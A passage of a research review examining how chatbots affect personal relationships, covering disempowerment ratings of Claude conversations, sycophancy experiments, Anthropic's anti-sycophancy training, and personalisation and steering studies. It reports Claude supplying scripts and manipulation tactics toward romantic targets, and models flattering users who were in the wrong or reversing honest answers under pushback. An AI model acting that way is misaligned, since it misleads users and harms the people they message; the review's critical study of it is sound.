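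### Scripts and regret

Opus also described what happened in the conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions into clusters. In one severe cluster, users asked for help before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. These conversations ran to 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with requests such as "what should I say" and "give me the script". Claude supplied the exact wording, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours"), and estimated the chances of success. It also suggested steps towards physical intimacy and ways to manipulate the other person. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one.

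According to the cluster's summary, they did this "without developing independent communication capacity". But a language model wrote that summary, and nobody tested how well these users could write alone. The framework also covers only harm to the user, though the person who received the manipulative messages may have been harmed more.

About 270 conversations (0.018%) contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. One summary describes about 50 cases in which people sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the exchanges ended in rejection or a worse quarrel.

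The complaint "it wasn't me" is more telling than "it didn't work", because it concerns whether the message was really the sender's own. But regret is an unreliable sign of inauthenticity. Someone who has just been blocked may disown a message that said exactly what they meant an hour earlier, and someone who succeeded with charm that wasn't their own has little reason to complain.

### Why potential is not proven harm

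Sharma and colleagues compare the chatbot to a doctor. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health, so the doctor always has some potential to disempower them. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's best interest as the patient sees it. Similarly, a ready-made apology need not disempower the sender, since it may say just what they wanted to say. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and usually could not tell what the user valued, whether they sent the message or what happened next.

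About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, so the 270 with signs of actual distortion amount to roughly one in 50. The true share is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never go back and tell Claude, but the data cannot show how much higher.

The researchers also argue that losing a skill is not always disempowering. People who use satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but they can still get where they want to go. The loss matters only if someone needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By this standard, Lansley would lose little if she never learned to write a good opening line, while a man who could no longer tell his wife that he was hurt would lose a great deal.

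It can be hard to know in advance which kind of skill is at stake. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. One user could not tell whether they were angry or just hurt until they described the feeling to ChatGPT and it asked them a question. If they had only asked for an angry message, they might have sent it before working out what they felt.

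Sharma and colleagues' study cannot show how many people are losing such skills. They instructed Opus not to consider whether a user should be developing their own skills when it rated action distortion. They measured dependence only as one of four "amplifying factors", conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, and found it severe in about one conversation in 2,500.

### What the approval ratings mean

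In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, which is unsurprising because those signs often included expressions of regret. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

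A company therefore cannot rely on approval ratings to detect these conversations. But the ratings do not show that people like being disempowered, because users did not see what a more careful assistant would have said and may have appreciated a kind, well-written message. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern held across topics, so more generous ratings of personal conversations cannot fully explain it.

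The ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training to score possible replies, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. This suggests that this kind of training doesn't encourage disempowering answers, but doesn't reliably prevent them either.

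### People who came to need it less

Wan and Hwang's interviews are more encouraging. Their 26 participants mostly wrote their own messages to people close to them. Jack, 24, said he could have come up with the wording himself, but that the AI gave him a perspective he had not considered. Maggie noticed that the AI's answers opened with empathy and ended with suggestions, and she began to acknowledge other people's good intentions before giving her own view.

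Richard, who is blind, wanted to go to his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused to let him. He thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and that he might not be safe in the crowd. It could not know what they were thinking, but the guess helped because it made him more willing to talk to them, which led to a conversation in which he could find out. A confident guess that they were ashamed of him might have prevented that conversation.

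About half of the participants said AI had really helped their relationships, and these participants' use tended to fall. The rest saw little or no effect, but most wanted to keep using it. Carina said it made her less harsh, and Wendy said it helped with her emotions.

Falling use does not establish that someone has learned, nor does steady use establish dependence. Some participants cut back because they feared dependence, but others may have had less to ask about. Jimmy, for example, credited AI with helping him get together with his girlfriend, and people in relationships have less need for help with first moves. Lansley could keep asking for opening lines for years and still be good at talking to people. Someone has learned if they now manage better without the AI than they did before they used it, and is dependent if they cannot manage without it. To tell which, researchers would have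 to observe the participants without the AI, which nobody did.

Some participants felt less sure of themselves. Coco, for example, doubted whether the good communicator was really her. Another participant pointed out that others could use the same AI in the same way, and wondered what new way of solving problems was left. Maggie sometimes felt as if her partner was dating the AI instead of her, which is nearly what the person in San Francisco had confessed to.

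The sample was small and self-selected. Wan and Hwang advertised on social media for people who had asked AI for suggestions about dealing with others, then recruited more through participants' contacts. Such an advertisement attracts people who like getting advice and is likely to miss those who only want drafts or who stopped using AI after it went badly. The participants were also young and mostly Chinese. Most of the Chinese participants used AI mainly for conflicts, while the others more often wanted ideas for pleasant things, such as surprising a partner, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. The link between benefit and falling use rests on what about 13 people remembered in one interview each, and Wan and Hwang did not interview the participants' partners or families.

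### Does it matter who writes the words?

One explanation for the difference between the two studies is that users in the romantic cluster sent the AI's words, while most interviewees wrote their own. People who write their own messages get practice and have to work out what they want to say.

Two studies of other tasks lend this some support. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who explained their reasoning to an AI while solving problems tended to do better later without it (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked it for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). These links are modest, and people who explain their reasoning may have been better at the problems from the start. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared an AI that co-wrote gratitude letters and reflections with people to one that only guided them. Co-writing was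 associated with larger gains in mood, but people who relied more on the AI's suggestions felt less in control of the writing. A similar trade-off might help explain why users approve of conversations in which they hand over a lot to the AI.

However, Sharma and colleagues' ratings cannot test the explanation, because it is partly built into the rating instructions. Under these instructions, AI-written personal messages count as a risk, while using AI "as a thinking partner" does not count as action distortion. Scripts will therefore tend to be rated worse than advice, whatever happens to users afterwards.

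The users' regrets are better evidence because they came from the users themselves. But the regrets followed messages that Claude had "coached" as well as ones it had drafted, so some users may have chosen their own words. Jimmy, by contrast, believes he can now manage alone, even though he used to ask the AI repeatedly what his next move should be, which could easily have earned a moderate rating.

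The words are also hard to separate from the strategy. Wang and Luppi point out that choosing words for a partner means anticipating how the partner will take them, so a chatbot that drafts a message also interprets the person who will read it. Someone who writes every word themselves may still have taken their whole view of the relationship from the chatbot. One man in Wang and Luppi's collection felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" when he argued with his girlfriend, who kept asking ChatGPT for relationship advice.

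Secrecy may matter to the recipient as much as who wrote the message. One woman posted that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. The most popular reply objected mainly to the lying. Another couple, stuck in an argument about chores, asked ChatGPT to explain each side to the other while both listened, and found that "neither of us had to be the bad guy". Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which favour stories of discovery and conflict, so their collection cannot show how common either reaction is. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who worked with Tai, told the Associated Press that people who would not be comfortable telling their partner they used AI should not use it. This check is useful because it covers advice from AI as well as wording, but some people will be uncomfortable about harmless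 help because suspected AI use is penalised.

Several other differences could explain the contrast between the two studies, most obviously users' vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and both disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm became more common as vulnerability rose. Someone going through a breakup may ask for scripts and regret what they send, but people in that state also regret messages they wrote themselves. The link between vulnerability and disempowerment potential is also uncertain, because Opus rated both from the same conversation, and a distressed tone may have raised both ratings.

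Many of the interviewees were trying to understand a parent or partner they already loved, while users in the romantic cluster wanted the next reply to someone they hoped to win over. That goal favours a quick script, and perhaps a manipulative one. Users in the romantic cluster also asked for help far more often. Lisa, one of the interviewees, turned to AI only when she had run out of ideas, so she still handled plenty of conversations alone. Someone who asks before every message loses that practice, although heavy use may be a result of anxiety or poor skills as well as a cause of them.

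Finally, the studies selected their cases differently. The romantic cluster came from the most worrying conversations in a very large sample, whereas the interviewees were volunteers looking back on their overall experience. The same person could appear in both, with one worrying conversation in the cluster and a positive account of AI's help in the interview.

Who writes the words probably makes some difference, because people rarely learn to do something they always leave to someone else. But neither study shows that it explains most of the contrast. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people who want help with dating or conflict to either an assistant that writes messages or one that only discusses what to say. Both groups would have the same limit on how often they could use the assistant, and researchers would measure vulnerability at the start. After some weeks, the researchers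 would remove the assistants, ask each person to handle a new situation alone, and ask the other people involved to judge how it went. If the group given ready-made messages did worse, having the messages written for them would be the likely reason.

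## Three weeks of affirming advice

A chatbot can affect a quarrel just by telling the user that they were right. Suppose Maya snaps at Daniel in front of the whole office, and that evening she asks a chatbot whether she went too far. It has only her account, in which Daniel was late again. If it replies that her frustration was justified, she may feel better and never apologise. Unwarranted affirmation of this kind is called sycophancy, and researchers have studied its effects after one conversation and over three weeks.

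### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how often chatbots affirm what users have done. Earlier researchers had mostly studied agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". But a chatbot can flatter a user while disagreeing with them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the statement but approves of the person.

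The researchers tested 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of their three sets of messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example from the study, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o responded that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

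The models also endorsed users more often than people did on ordinary requests for advice, where the human rate was 39%. The paper gives the overall gap as 49%. This is apparently in percentage points, because it includes the forum posts, for which the human rate was zero by design.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four forum disputes, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating with the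 affirming AI minus the average with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. What people wrote is better evidence than a rating, although apologising in a message composed for researchers is easier than apologising in person.

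The tone of the reply did not change these results. People trusted advice more when they believed a human had written it, but affirmation swayed them just as much when they knew it came from an AI. They also rated the affirming replies as better and said they were more likely to return for advice. Some called the affirming AI "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. One possible reason for its influence is that the affirming replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

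The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral AI. If people felt more in the right after affirmation than after disapproval, affirmation may have raised their confidence, disapproval may have lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

### Support that people expect from friends

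Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral AI in five studies with 3,075 Americans. They used the same version of GPT-4o throughout and varied its instructions. Because language models tend to affirm users, GPT-4o first wrote each neutral reply without being told what stance to take, and a second pass then removed any validating language.

The researchers first asked 228 people to describe a situation they wanted advice about. Each person then rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about it, either with someone close to them or with a chatbot. These included information, emotional support and esteem support (being made to feel capable and valued). People typically associated emotional and esteem support with close friends and family.

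In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the affirming or the neutral AI. A single conversation with the affirming AI gave people the emotional and esteem support they would normally look for from those close to them.

In the third study, 592 people also named someone they would normally ask for advice. After talking to the affirming AI, they expected it to take more effort to make this person understand them. The researchers did not observe any conversations with that person, so they could not check whether the expectation was right. But even a mistaken expectation could matter if it makes someone like Maya less inclined to call a friend.

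### Twelve conversations in three weeks

The fourth study randomly assigned 1,364 people to three weeks with an affirming AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no AI. Participants with an AI had four conversations a week, each 7 to 20 turns long. They chose from 16 topics, most of them about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The group with no AI only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

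By the end, people with the affirming AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contact than people with the neutral AI (an average of 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, *d* = 0.20). Both groups reported spending about the same amount of time with others (*d* = −0.03), so there is no sign that the affirming AI made its users withdraw.

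Ibrahim and colleagues registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not as one of the study's four main outcomes. Registering it in advance makes the finding more trustworthy than one noticed afterwards, but the finding still needs to be replicated. If the two AIs had the same effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, after correction for multiple comparisons.

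The satisfaction result also compares only two groups of AI users. The neutral AI might have raised people's satisfaction while the affirming one left it unchanged, in which case nobody's social life would have come to seem worse. A comparison with people who used no AI would help to rule this out, but the satisfaction figures do not include one. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the group with no AI had nothing to do between surveys. The other groups spent twelve sessions thinking about their own questionable decisions, which might affect how they felt about their friends whatever the AI said.

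The affirming AI had no measurable effect on emotional wellbeing compared with the neutral or challenging one. Its other effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or agreeable personalities, so there is no evidence that only lonely or compliant users are at risk.

### Why friends might seem to fall short

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people judge their friends against the AI. If so, friends could seem disappointing without having become any worse at listening. A friend has to listen and ask questions, and sometimes misunderstands, while an affirming chatbot seems to understand at once. People who used the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by an average of 0.56 points. For people who used the affirming AI, the gap was 0.13 points.

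To test this idea, the researchers used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. Here the proposed chain runs from the affirming AI to a narrower gap, and from a narrower gap to lower satisfaction. The calculation multiplies the two links:

change in the gap = 0.56 − 0.13 = 0.43 points

estimated effect passing through the gap = 0.079 points of satisfaction

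implied loss of satisfaction per point of narrowing = 0.079 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.18

total difference in satisfaction = 5.70 − 5.51 = 0.19 points

The gap therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the total difference. Once the researchers controlled for it, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. They took this as a sign that satisfaction fell because the AI came so close to the people in participants' lives. But the remaining difference, about 0.11 points, is more than half of the original. It could be due to chance or to some other effect of affirmation that the study was too small to detect.

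The evidence for the second link in the chain is also much weaker than for the first. The computer randomly assigned people to an AI, so it is reasonable to conclude that the affirming AI narrowed the gap, but the gap was not randomly assigned. A participant who fell out with a sister that week would probably feel both less understood by other people and less satisfied with their company, and this could look like an effect of the comparison with AI in the analysis.

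One of the two ratings that make up the gap is how well other people understand the participant, which is close to a rating of social satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the result on its own. Participants may have been comparing the AI with other people, but the result could also come mostly from their ratings of other people.

A better test would separate understanding from approval. One AI could show that it understood how Maya felt but still tell her she owed Daniel an apology, while another could approve of what she did without showing much understanding. If people became less satisfied with their friends after using the first AI, a likely cause would be that they were comparing their friends with it. Removing sycophancy would then not solve the problem, because an honest chatbot that listened well could have the same effect.

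### What people chose

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation about a situation of their own with each of three AIs, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. The AIs appeared in random order with no description of their style. When asked which AI they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of people chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the affirming AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said that its advice was the most objective. Both groups were about equally likely to say that the AI they chose gave the most useful advice, so people do not seem to prefer affirmation because they believe it leads to better decisions.

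Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that companies are unlikely to solve the problem by letting users choose an AI's style. This is plausible for the majority, who chose the affirming AI. But 45.4% chose one of the other two, so the option would still help many people if they chose similarly in their own chatbot. Participants also chose after only three exchanges with each AI. Someone who enjoys immediate agreement might tire of it after twelve conversations, or come to rely on it. People had already shown the same liking for affirmation in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and in the high approval ratings that Claude's users gave to potentially disempowering conversations.

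### Does affirmation make people blame each other?

In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether an AI that takes someone's side in a quarrel makes them think worse of the other person. If it does, a chatbot that keeps taking their side might make them less satisfied with their social lives, which would be a simpler explanation than a comparison with AI. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the affirming AI did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral AI, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

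This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a single affirming conversation made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. The studies' different comparison groups probably explain much of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, so their results could reflect the effect of disapproval as much as the effect of affirmation. The three-week study supports this reading. People with the affirming AI were more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one.

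The studies also measured different things. Maya could become more convinced that she was entitled to raise her voice, yet blame Daniel no more than before. She could also blame him no more than she should and still not apologise, because the chatbot never suggested apologising. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed the advice in the three-week study and found that the affirming AI's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other AIs' advice.

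The additional study does not show that affirmation is harmless. If criticism makes people more willing to apologise, a chatbot that withholds deserved criticism leaves them worse advised than a candid friend would, even if it doesn't make them angrier. But the evidence that affirming AI actively turns people against each other is weak. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare affirming, neutral and disapproving AIs in one trial, measure both blame and willingness to apologise, and ask the other person whether they received an apology.

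The three-week results may also overstate what happens in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where uncritical support would be most likely to do harm, whereas many people who ask for advice have done nothing wrong. They also instructed the affirming AI to be sycophantic, and they used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well behind the models people use now. Participants earned money for their time and a bonus for finishing, so they may have talked to the AI more regularly than they otherwise would have.

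In other respects, the study may understate the effect. Three weeks is short, and someone who asks a chatbot about every disagreement could hold twelve conversations in a few days. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects could matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That depends on whether the effects last, grow or fade, and the study ended too soon to show which.

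### Sycophancy in real relationship advice

How much these findings matter outside experiments depends on how often chatbots affirm people without good reason. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the best estimate for one company's models. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 12% of these concerned relationships. Anthropic then used an AI model to assess whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view when challenged, praised only what deserved it and spoke frankly.

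Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In some cases, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness, much as it had in some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

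These rates are far below the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Their study deliberately used posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Many of Claude's users presumably had a reasonable case, and agreeing with them would not have been sycophantic.

Anthropic suspected that part of the problem was users pushing back, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or adding more and more one-sided detail. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The company believes that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral under pressure when it has heard only one side.

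More frequent pushback cannot explain most of the excess, however. If those two rates applied equally to every topic, the expected rates of sycophancy would be:

relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 10.9%

other topics: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% ≈ 10.4%

The extra pushback would explain only about half a percentage point of the 16-point gap between the rate for relationships and the rate for all guidance. Pushback may have a stronger effect when people talk about relationships, or Claude may be more inclined to agree in these conversations from the start. One obvious possible reason is that users give one-sided accounts, and a chatbot can't check a claim about Daniel the way it can check one about tax law. The link between pushback and sycophancy is also partly built into the measurement, because one of the tests was whether Claude kept to its view when challenged, and Claude could fail that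 test only if the user challenged it.

Training chatbots to sound warm probably also makes them more agreeable. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and two colleagues retrained five AI models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no difference to how far affirmation swayed people. Both findings can be true, because Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply but kept its advice the same, whereas retraining a model to be warm can change the advice as well. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that memory of past conversations may also make chatbots more agreeable.

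### Attempts to reduce it

Anthropic used the patterns of pushback it had found to write artificial relationship scenarios for training. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behavior. Anthropic used this training for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The company tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which users had shared through its feedback button. It gave the new model the beginning of each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so this made it harder for the new model to change course. In one case, someone asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the texts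 were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship advice. It also improved on other kinds of guidance. Anthropic warns that many things change from one model to the next and that it had no otherwise identical model without the new training to compare, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from that training. The company also tested only conversations that had already gone wrong, so the result does not mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to about 12%.

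Later tests are less specific to relationships. Anthropic found sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but this was a general result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists no separate test of relationship advice. The company did find that this model was less honest under pressure than other recent models, but the pressure came from system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model before users arrive, and not from users arguing about their partners.

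Sonnet 5 also gave slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This matters because Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that disapproval can also change people's minds. A chatbot wouldn't help Maya by telling her she was right to shout at Daniel, or by criticising her for calmly asking him to finish his half on time. She already gives in too easily, and unwarranted criticism could persuade her to apologise for the one thing she had done well.

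## Personalised relationship advice and the measurement of long-term effects

A chatbot would be less likely to criticise Maya for the wrong thing if it had information about how readily she gives in. ChatGPT and Gemini both offer personalisation, which means adapting answers to information about the user. This might improve the advice, but it might also make people feel closer to the chatbot and more willing to do what it suggests. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how much difference personalisation makes over five days.

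### Five days of relationship advice

The 992 people who completed the study talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers set the topics: what people value in a relationship, how they show affection, someone who drains their energy, an old hurt, and a difficult conversation they needed to have. Before the conversations began, everyone filled in a long questionnaire about their life, personality and values, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first started afresh every day, the second received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the third received a profile that an AI had written from the questionnaire.

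People noticed the personalisation (*d* = 0.67 with memory and 0.79 with the profile), but it did not make them feel measurably closer to the chatbot. After each session, they rated their closeness by choosing one of seven pictures in which two circles, representing themselves and the AI, overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in every group, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. Average closeness over the week was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile. The profile's true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.3 points, so the study rules out a large effect but not a small one.

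Ratings of usefulness and competence also rose in all three groups. The researchers attribute these trends to repeated exposure. The topics may also have contributed. If people took them in the listed order, they moved from general values on the first day to a conversation they dreaded on the last.

After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.34 points out of seven with memory and 0.39 with the profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone before they have built up any rapport. That cannot explain the result for the memory chatbot, which had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that detailed instructions on tailoring answers, which only the personalised chatbots had, may have caused the difference. Willingness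 later rose in every group, and the profile group's shortfall had roughly halved by the end.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with self-reports. The number of personal details in people's messages grew faster with the memory chatbot than with the ordinary one, yet users of the memory chatbot did not describe their conversations as any more intimate. The difference was small, but people may have been telling the chatbot more without realising it.

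### Comfort with asking people for advice

Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, and a chatbot for advice on personal issues. Akbulut and colleagues report that people who used the ordinary or memory chatbot became less comfortable asking other people. Those whose chatbot had a profile stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The decline would be the study's most important result for social habits, because someone who is less comfortable asking a friend may stop doing it.

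The paper's coefficients are weaker evidence of a fall in comfort with human advisers than that account suggests. Each coefficient is the difference between people's final comfort with a human adviser and their final comfort with the chatbot, after adjusting for where each rating started. For friends, it is −0.62. Suppose someone begins at 5 out of 7 for both. They could finish at 5 for friends and 5.62 for the chatbot, or at 4.38 for friends and 5 for the chatbot. Both outcomes give a difference of −0.62, but the person has become less comfortable with friends only in the second.

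The wording of the chatbot question also changed. At the start it referred to chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and at the end to the one participants had just used for five days. People may be more comfortable with a chatbot they know, which would widen the gap without any change in how they feel about their friends.

Even if the fall were real, the study could not show that AI caused it, because every participant used AI. Someone who spends a week thinking about a draining relationship, an old hurt and a conversation they dread might become warier of confiding in people even if they did the thinking in a notebook. A group that wrote about the same topics without a chatbot would have shown how much of the change came from the topics.

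The random assignment does support comparisons between the chatbots. Comfort with experts, measured relative to comfort with the chatbot, ended up 0.30 points higher in the profile group than among people who used the ordinary chatbot. The profile group's comfort with the chatbot was 0.07 points lower, so its comfort with experts was about 0.23 points higher on a seven-point scale. The same calculation gives a difference of 0.18 points for friends, for which the evidence was weaker.

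Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with stored survey data seems like a machine and so does not replace a human adviser, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person. But they report the same fall among users of the ordinary chatbot, which remembered nothing from one day to the next. Something other than human-like memory must therefore explain at least part of the pattern.

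### Whether people follow the advice and benefit from it

Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they would act on the chatbot's advice, but not whether they had done so. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether they had followed the advice, two to three weeks after a single conversation. The team, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a health, career or relationship problem with one of eight versions of the chatbot, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies.

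Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the advice. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, another modest effect of personalisation. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60% said they had followed the advice even when an AI judged it to be highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

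People who discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing straight afterwards than people who chatted about a hobby, and about the same wellbeing by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice gained more wellbeing than those who had not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues point out that someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

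People may also say they followed a chatbot's advice when it didn't change what they did. Some will have remembered an intention as an action, or wanted to seem consistent. Others will have done what they had already planned. If a chatbot tells Maya to speak to Daniel before the next deadline and she does, she can truthfully say she followed its advice, even though she had wanted to be more direct before she asked for it.

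Wellbeing is also not the best measure of what Maya wants. She might feel worse after a tense talk with Daniel and still be glad she had it. The study also had no group without AI, so the similar results at follow-up could mean that both conversations helped or that neither did. The researchers report that wellbeing had returned roughly to its starting level, which makes a lasting benefit from either conversation less likely.

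### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

In a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for instance through jokes, expressions of feeling and claims to have had experiences of its own.

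They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a kind of behaviour inside a language model. At one stage of the model's processing, they added a multiple of this list to the numbers the model had computed:

steered activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1 the chatbot strongly sought a relationship, at λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers could adjust λ in small steps, much as a drug trial compares doses. In tests, asking a steered chatbot to "act more like a tool" barely changed its behaviour, whereas similar requests easily changed chatbots that had been given only written instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier sessions.

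In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They never found the relationship-seeking chatbots significantly more helpful.

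Even so, people with the relationship-seeking chatbots felt 6 points sadder on average when each week's conversations ended, and they finished the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". Over the month, 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

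The sadness is harder to interpret than the ratings because it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid routine that most of them said they enjoyed.

The friendlier chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 SD, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). These estimates are precise enough to rule out even effects that researchers usually call small. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 SD).

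To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with a separate sample of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The people who debated policy for a month had better emotional health than this sample, and those who discussed personal matters for a month had about the same. This is better evidence that the personal conversations failed to help than that they did harm. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, so the samples may have differed from the start.

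The month-long trial also suggests that the DeepMind results may not hold beyond five days. Closeness grew in the shorter study, but in the longer one people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. The DeepMind participants found relationship advice more useful each day, while Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations became less helpful relative to policy debates. The studies used different questions and chatbots, so these findings do not contradict each other, but a trend over one week may reverse by the fourth.

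### What chat logs and ratings leave out

AI companies have records of far more conversations than any trial could include, and some of these continue for months. But the effect of a conversation is a difference between two things, only one of which ever happens:

effect = what the user did after asking the AI − what the same user would have done without asking

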